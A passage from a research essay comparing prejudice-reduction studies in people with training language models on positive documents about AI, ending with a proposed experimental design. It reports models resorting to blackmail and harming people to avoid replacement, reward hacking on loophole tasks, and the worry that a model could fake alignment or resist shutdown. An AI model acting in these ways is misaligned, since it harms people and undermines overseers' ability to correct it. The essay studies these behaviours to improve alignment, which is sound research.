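Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations like those in the tests, and it did better on a broader automated check for misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on near-copies of a test can improve the score on that test without reducing misbehaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those in its training.

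This is good evidence that a model learns more from well-reasoned examples than from good conduct alone, but weaker evidence that the ethical content of the reasoning explains the difference. In the last step of writing the advice, Claude compared each answer with the relevant part of its constitution and rewrote it. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%, almost as high as with no training. But the rewriting could have improved the reasons, the advice itself, or both. A useful control would keep the good actions but give only practical reasons for them, such as that the blackmail would probably fail.

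The result seems to conflict with the canvassing experiments, in which arguments alone changed nobody's mind. But the voters were hearing someone else's arguments, and Kalla and Broockman think people resist these partly to avoid admitting a mistake. A model in training has no comparable reason to resist. It also learns to produce the reasoning as its own, which is closer to what the canvassers wanted when they encouraged voters to reach the conclusion themselves.

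Making the training chats more varied also helped. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and longer, more varied background instructions to the chats with harmful requests that they used in reinforcement learning. The requests stayed the same and the tools were useless for them, but behaviour in the blackmail and sabotage tests still improved faster than with the plain chats. Variety might matter because good behaviour practised in one setting may not carry over to another, as the football league suggests.

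Nobody has published a direct test of whether the benefit of the advice lasts. Kutasov and colleagues did not test the advice on its own in their reinforcement-learning experiment. Anthropic has used all these methods together in its commercial models since Claude Opus 4.5, which never resorted to blackmail in the company's tests. That suggests the combined benefit can last through full commercial training, but it doesn't show how much the advice contributes. A simple way to find out would be to take the advice-trained model and the model trained on near-copies of the tests, fine-tune both on the same unrelated work, and then test them again.

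### Borrowing the psychologists' methods

Other researchers have applied interventions for people to models almost literally. In *Breaking Bias, Building Bridges*, Raj, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) tried to simulate contact in text. They asked three older models questions such as whether to work with deaf students on a project. Some prompts first described a good experience with deaf classmates, and others a bad one. On yes-or-no questions like this, Llama 2 gave a biased answer 27% of the time with no description, 19% after a good experience and 38% after a bad one.

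The pattern resembles the effect of contact on people, but it has a simpler explanation. If a prompt describes a speaker who admires deaf classmates, a model that continues text well will give an answer that fits that attitude.

The researchers then trained Llama 2 on the approved answers. After training on the yes-or-no questions, the model gave biased answers to 5% of the questions about how likely such contact was, down from 50%. Half of these questions were about friendly acts and half about unfriendly ones, so a model that always answered "likely" would score 50% without favouring anyone. The training may therefore have taught the model to respond to the content of each question as much as it reduced any bias.

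In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) adapted the five strategies from the habit-breaking programme, turning each into a three-step procedure. For counter-stereotypes, the model checks whether the text relies on a stereotype, imagines someone who contradicts it, and adds concrete details about that person. They tried putting a worked example in the prompt, training the model on 500 examples, and having the model answer freely and then revise its answer using the steps.

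On each of the three models tested, the two methods that included revision had the best average rank across five tests of bias, ahead of eleven earlier techniques. Training alone brought modest and less consistent gains. But it used only 500 examples, compared with the 10,000 that Anthropic used, so this result doesn't show that training is the wrong approach. The five strategies performed about equally well, so the habit of checking for a stereotype and thinking again may matter more than the particular strategy.

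The methods also reduced bias by up to 14.8 percentage points on topics that the training examples had not covered. This tests whether the reduction carries over to new contexts. The main experiments in both studies did not then train the models further on something else, so they do not show whether the smaller gains from training would last.

Revision leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and its first answer is as biased as before, so revision suppresses the bias without changing the disposition behind it. The students in the habit-breaking programme were trying to do much the same when they caught stereotyped thoughts and replaced them, but within two weeks they were doing this less often. A developer, however, can make a model revise every answer, so the benefit should last for as long as the developer pays for the extra computing time.

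## How far the comparison between people and models holds

Someone who knows the research on people might predict that positive text about AI will stop working after a while. The prediction rests on an argument by analogy:

1. Brief exposure to counter-stereotypes improved people's test scores, but the improvement did not last.
2. Positive text about AI is the same kind of intervention.
3. Whatever made the effects fade in people has a counterpart in models.
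4. We should therefore expect the effects of positive text about AI to fade.

The evidence about people is strong but covers a narrow range of cases. The exercises in Lai and colleagues' 2016 study took about five minutes, targeted implicit racial attitudes, and lost most of their effect within days. The canvassers' conversations were nearly as short, yet some of their effects on voters' stated views lasted at least three months, so an intervention's effects don't fade just because it is short.

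An argument by analogy also needs similarities that are relevant to its conclusion. If one white tablet wears off after four hours, we have reason to expect the same of another that has the same active ingredient, but not of one that is merely the same colour. Psychologists still disagree about why the effects of the exercises faded in people, so it is hard to tell whether the same cause is present in models.

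### Five minutes or one per cent of everything

Both interventions present examples that contradict a common belief about a group, but in very different amounts. In Tice and colleagues' main experiment, good documents made up about 1% of all the text used to train the model before post-training. For a twenty-year-old who is awake 16 hours a day, 1% of waking life is about 1,170 hours, or 14,000 times as long as a five-minute exercise. For the version of the model trained on these documents only in midtraining, the share was about a tenth as large, equivalent to over 100 hours.

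A long change in someone's surroundings is a closer comparison. In a 2004 study, Nilanjana Dasgupta, who co-wrote the original quiz experiment, and Shaki Asgari followed women through their first year at either a women's college or a coeducational one. According to a summary by the Full Potential Initiative, an education project, both groups began with a similar implicit bias towards seeing men as leaders and women as supporters. A year later, Dasgupta and Asgari found that the bias had disappeared at the women's college and grown stronger at the coeducational one. The number of female professors the students had encountered accounted for much of the difference.

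The students had chosen their colleges, so those at the women's college might have changed anyway. A study in India avoids this problem because the government had reserved the post of chief councillor for women in randomly selected villages. *Powerful Women* reports that villagers who had never been required to have a female leader rated a hypothetical woman as less effective than a man with identical performance. Long exposure to a female leader eliminated this bias among men and weakened stereotypes about gender roles, but villagers still preferred male leaders as much as before.

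Dasgupta and Asgari tested students who were still at college and still around the same professors. The study shows that a year of exposure can have a large effect, but not that the effect lasts after the exposure ends. A model's exposure to positive documents usually ends before post-training begins, so any effect has to last without further exposure, which is a harder test than the one in the study. More exposure does not guarantee a lasting effect in models either. Baines and colleagues found that a few conflicting examples outweighed millions of tokens of documents.

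Documents can also give reasons, which most of the exercises for people did not. Li and colleagues tested the effect of giving reasons with three specifications that shared the same five rules. One contained only the rules, another also explained the values behind them, and the third divided each rule into many smaller ones. The two longer specifications were the same length, and the amount of training was the same for all three. Li and colleagues then gave the models agent tasks in which the models could harm someone to avoid being replaced.

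Models trained on the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted their own safety policies to justify causing harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this at a rate of 20% with the bare rules, 12% with smaller rules added and 2% with explanations added. The two longer specifications were equal in length, so the explanations must have contributed something besides extra text. But both additions reduced misbehaviour overall, so adding explanations is not the only way to improve a specification.

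Positive text about AI therefore differs from the IAT exercises in amount and content. It is most like them when it consists of a few documents that show good AIs without explaining why they act as they do.

### What could make the effects fade

Each explanation for the fading in people has a different counterpart in models. The students' surroundings may have brought the old associations back, but this wouldn't happen to a finished model in the same way, because conversations don't change its parameters. The old text could still have interfered during training, because Tice and colleagues mixed their good documents with ordinary web text, including the usual stories about AI. But they also trained a version with most of the web text's discussion of AI removed, and it performed about as well as the unfiltered version.

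If the exercises only masked stable associations, the counterpart in models is the elasticity that Ji and colleagues describe, which can return a model toward its earlier behavior only when someone trains it further. If the students only kept a rule in mind during the test, the closest counterpart is an instruction in a prompt, which stops working when the developer removes it. In that case, the effects of training on documents need not fade at all.

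The developer also chooses most of the model's later training, whereas a psychologist cannot choose what volunteers see after they leave the laboratory. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewarding a model for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved its behaviour on dozens of tests, including some outside the areas covered in training. The improvement persisted under adversarial pressure. A developer who follows positive documents with training like this reinforces their lesson, much as the women's college did whenever a student attended a class taught by a woman.

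Other training may reward the old behaviour, and few studies of people have applied such strong pressure. If a programming task has a loophole, reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to cheat each time cheating succeeds, over thousands of attempts. To put people under similar pressure, Lai and colleagues would have had to pay students for months to treat Black classmates unfairly. No ethics committee would allow that, so research on prejudice can't show how well a new attitude would hold up under such pressure.

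Developers do not usually intend to reward cheating, but they may do so by accident. Kutasov and colleagues warn that the tasks used to improve models' abilities are multiplying and changing quickly, so safety training that was once enough may not be enough in future. They also say that their methods do not solve the problem of keeping rewards consistent with the constitution.

We can roughly compare people and models by dividing each effect after the delay or later training by the effect before it, with both measured against a control group. In Lai and colleagues' study, the average effect fell from 0.35 to 0.06, so 17% remained. Tice and colleagues' good documents lowered misaligned choices by 36 percentage points before post-training and 25 points after it, so 69% remained, although the two tests used different system prompts. Baines and colleagues' charter documents made their largest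 model 53 points more likely to follow the charter, but only 8 points more likely after the conflicting examples, so 15% remained.

The students and the charter-trained model kept a similar share of the initial effect, but for different reasons. Nobody had tried to change the students back, while later training had taught the model to drop the charter. So the research on people does not justify predicting in general that positive text will stop working. We should expect its effects to stay the same until someone trains the model again, and then to depend on what that training rewards.

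The documents could have lasting consequences even if later training erased all their direct effects. Some researchers worry that a model might acquire a bad goal early in post-training, then pretend to be aligned so that further training doesn't remove the goal. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model which starts post-training close to the intended values may be less likely to acquire such a goal, though nobody has tested this.

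### A stereotype about one's own kind

None of the participants in Lai and colleagues' study were Black, and the test they took was about a group they didn't belong to. A model that learns from stories about AIs learns a stereotype about its own kind, and developers then train it to play a member of that group. The closest research on people is therefore about those who belong to the stereotyped group.

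The term "self-fulfilling" comes from sociology. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, imagined a healthy bank that collapses because depositors hear a rumour that it is failing and rush to withdraw more money than it can pay out at once. He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that makes people act in a way that makes the belief true. He thought this happened only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't alter its orbit. Language models are a new case, because they learn from what people predict about them.

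In Merton's main examples, a belief about people comes true through what others do. White trade unionists believed that Black workers were natural strikebreakers and kept them out of the unions. Thousands of Black workers, shut out of many other jobs, then took work from employers whose staff were on strike, which seemed to prove the unionists right. The workers did not have to believe anything bad about themselves for this to happen. In self-fulfilling misalignment, the text affects the model's own conduct more directly. Merton's closest example is a student so sure of failing an exam that they worry instead of studying.

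Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy also requires the belief to be false at first, as in his example, where the bank was sound before the rumour started. But a capable AI might resist being switched off regardless of what it had read, because staying on helps with almost any goal. Warnings about this behaviour would then have been accurate, and stories about good AIs would have to counteract that incentive as well as the influence of the warnings.

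Merton also mentions the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy" that prevents what it predicts. Researchers who publish warnings about AI hope that developers will act on them, but the same warnings can end up in training text. A single paper might reduce the danger by persuading its human readers while also increasing it by influencing a model.

Merton doubted that educational campaigns could end racial prejudice, partly because many teachers shared the prejudices they were supposed to correct. Synthetic documents may have a similar weakness, since the language models that write them learned from the same stories about AI. Merton had more confidence in changing institutions, and used bank failures as an example. An average of 635 American banks a year suspended operations during the 1920s, and 2,276 a year around the crash of 1929. In the twelve years after the government introduced deposit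 insurance and other banking laws, the average fell to 28.

Other things about the economy changed in those years too, but deposit insurance gave depositors less reason to act on a rumour, even if they believed it. By the same reasoning, a developer should worry more about whether training rewards cheating than about whether the model has read that AIs cheat.

Psychologists have tested more directly what happens when people think about a stereotype of their own group. According to the theory of stereotype threat, people perform worse when they fear confirming such a stereotype. Johns, Schmader and Martens (2005) found that women did worse on a mathematics test after hearing that it measured differences between the sexes. The effect was large (d = −0.82), but only 45 women took part.

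The *Registered Replication Report* that Stoevenbelt and others published in 2026 repeated the experiment in eight laboratories. Among 822 women, the effect was −0.006, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.14. Even the most harmful effect in that range is less than a fifth of the original. Flore, Mulder and Wicherts, in *The influence of gender stereotype threat on mathematics test scores*, found no overall effect in an experiment with 2,064 Dutch high school students. *Does Stereotype Threat Contribute to the Political Knowledge Gender Gap?* describes a replication with 1,502 people. Men knew more about politics than women, but reminding people of the stereotype made no difference.

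Murphy defends the theory in *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*, arguing that people's fear of confirming a stereotype is real even when their scores don't fall, and that scores fall only when the test is very hard and the result matters to the person. Murphy also cites a meta-analysis in which the effect on women's mathematics scores had weakened over time, while effects on Black people persisted. One critic replied that the original theory was about people confirming a stereotype, so it can't survive as a theory only about the fear of doing so.

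These experiments are a poor guide to models, because the mechanisms differ. The women wanted to solve the problems, and according to the theory, worry impaired their performance. A model does not need to worry about a stereotype to conform to it. If its training text makes an AI character likely to resist shutdown, a model that is good at continuing stories will have the character resist.

A woman taking a mathematics test can judge her ability from years of experience as well as from stereotypes. A base model has never been an assistant, so it has to predict how one behaves almost entirely from what people have written. At first, a stereotype may therefore influence a model more than it would a person, but it may lose some of that influence once post-training provides direct examples of the assistant's behaviour.

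The history of stereotype threat is more useful as a warning about method. An experiment with 45 women found a large effect that eight laboratories could not reproduce. Most experiments on positive text about AI have trained each version of a model only once, so their results may not replicate either.

### Designing a better test

A test that drew on both fields would start with one base model, large enough to work as an agent after further training. Researchers would train copies of it on equal amounts of different text:

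- ordinary web text, as the baseline
- documents in which AIs behave well, with no explanation
- documents in which AIs behave well in the same situations and explain why
- documents in which AIs behave badly in the same situations
- the same good behaviour and explanations, but with human characters
- descriptions of safety tests and how researchers score them, with no recommendation to behave well

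The bad documents would show whether the message matters or only the topic. If stories about good people worked as well as stories about good AIs, it would not matter much that the stereotype is about the model's own kind. The descriptions of safety tests would serve the same purpose as Lai and colleagues' instructions for faking the IAT. If these descriptions improved scores as much as the good documents did, the scores would probably reflect how well a model recognises a test.

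The baseline has to receive as much text as the other copies. OpenAI's baseline skipped midtraining, while the copies trained on good and bad documents each received an extra 340 million tokens. The extra training might help explain why both copies did at least as well as the baseline on the chat tests. Baines and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their control model general text instead.

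Each version also needs several training runs. Suppose the results of repeated runs have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With four runs per version, the difference between two versions would have a standard error of 5 × √(1/4 + 1/4), or about 3.5 points, so it would need to exceed about 9 points to be statistically significant. With one run per version, researchers can't estimate how much the runs vary. Tice and colleagues cite evidence that repeated runs are surprisingly alike, but nobody has shown that this holds for misbehaviour in agent tasks.

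The researchers would give every copy the same short training in chat and tool use, then test it. Next, they would train separate copies with reinforcement learning on ordinary mathematics and programming, on tasks that reward good conduct, or on tasks that reward cheating. This would distinguish effects that fade under any further training from those that disappear only when training rewards the opposite behavior.

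The researchers would repeat the tests during and after this training, comparing each version with the baseline at the same stage. OpenAI found that scores on all its chat tests except blackmail improved as reinforcement learning went on. Without a baseline, researchers could mistake that general improvement for a lasting effect of the documents, just as they could mistake the effect of practice with the IAT for a lasting effect of an exercise.

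The agent tasks should involve situations that the documents do not describe. They should also be new to the model, so that it has not been trained on text about the test and its purpose. Kutasov and colleagues ensured this by using models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published its blackmail scenario.

Finally, the researchers should publish their plan in advance, including the main outcome and how they will analyse it. If a team runs 20 independent tests on two identical models, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one shows a significant difference at the 5% level. A team that chooses its main test after seeing the results can easily choose a false positive.

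Psychological Science Accelerator's study of stereotype threat, *PSA005*, is a good example to follow. This network of laboratories planned to test about 2,700 Black students at 27 American sites, comparing three procedures that might increase the threat and three that might reduce it. Psychological Science Accelerator's *Using crowdfunding to finish the largest stereotype threat project* (2022) reports that *Nature Human Behaviour* accepted the study in principle as a registered report, meaning the journal judged the plan before the researchers had any results. They had recruited 1,025 students by October 2022. The researchers include Murphy, who defends the theory, and involving a defender in the design makes it harder for either side to object afterwards that the test was unfair.

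The main experiments on models already have many of these features:

| Feature | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI | Kutasov and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Baines and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several interventions, one baseline | Yes | Good and bad documents only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Documents with the opposite message | Yes | Yes | No | Rival values, in a toy experiment | Yes |
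| Several training runs | No | No | None reported | Four in most experiments | In a few cases |
| Tests before and after reinforcement learning | No reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | No reinforcement learning | In some experiments |
| Held-out agent tasks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, on themes the documents cover | In one experiment |

None of the five teams appears to have registered a plan in advance. Li and colleagues went furthest in repeating runs, and OpenAI went furthest in tracking the effects of both good and bad documents through reinforcement learning to agent tasks. A team could combine these strengths by adding eight models to Li and colleagues' four, with four trained on documents with the opposite message and four on ordinary text, and then putting all twelve through OpenAI's kind of reasoning training.
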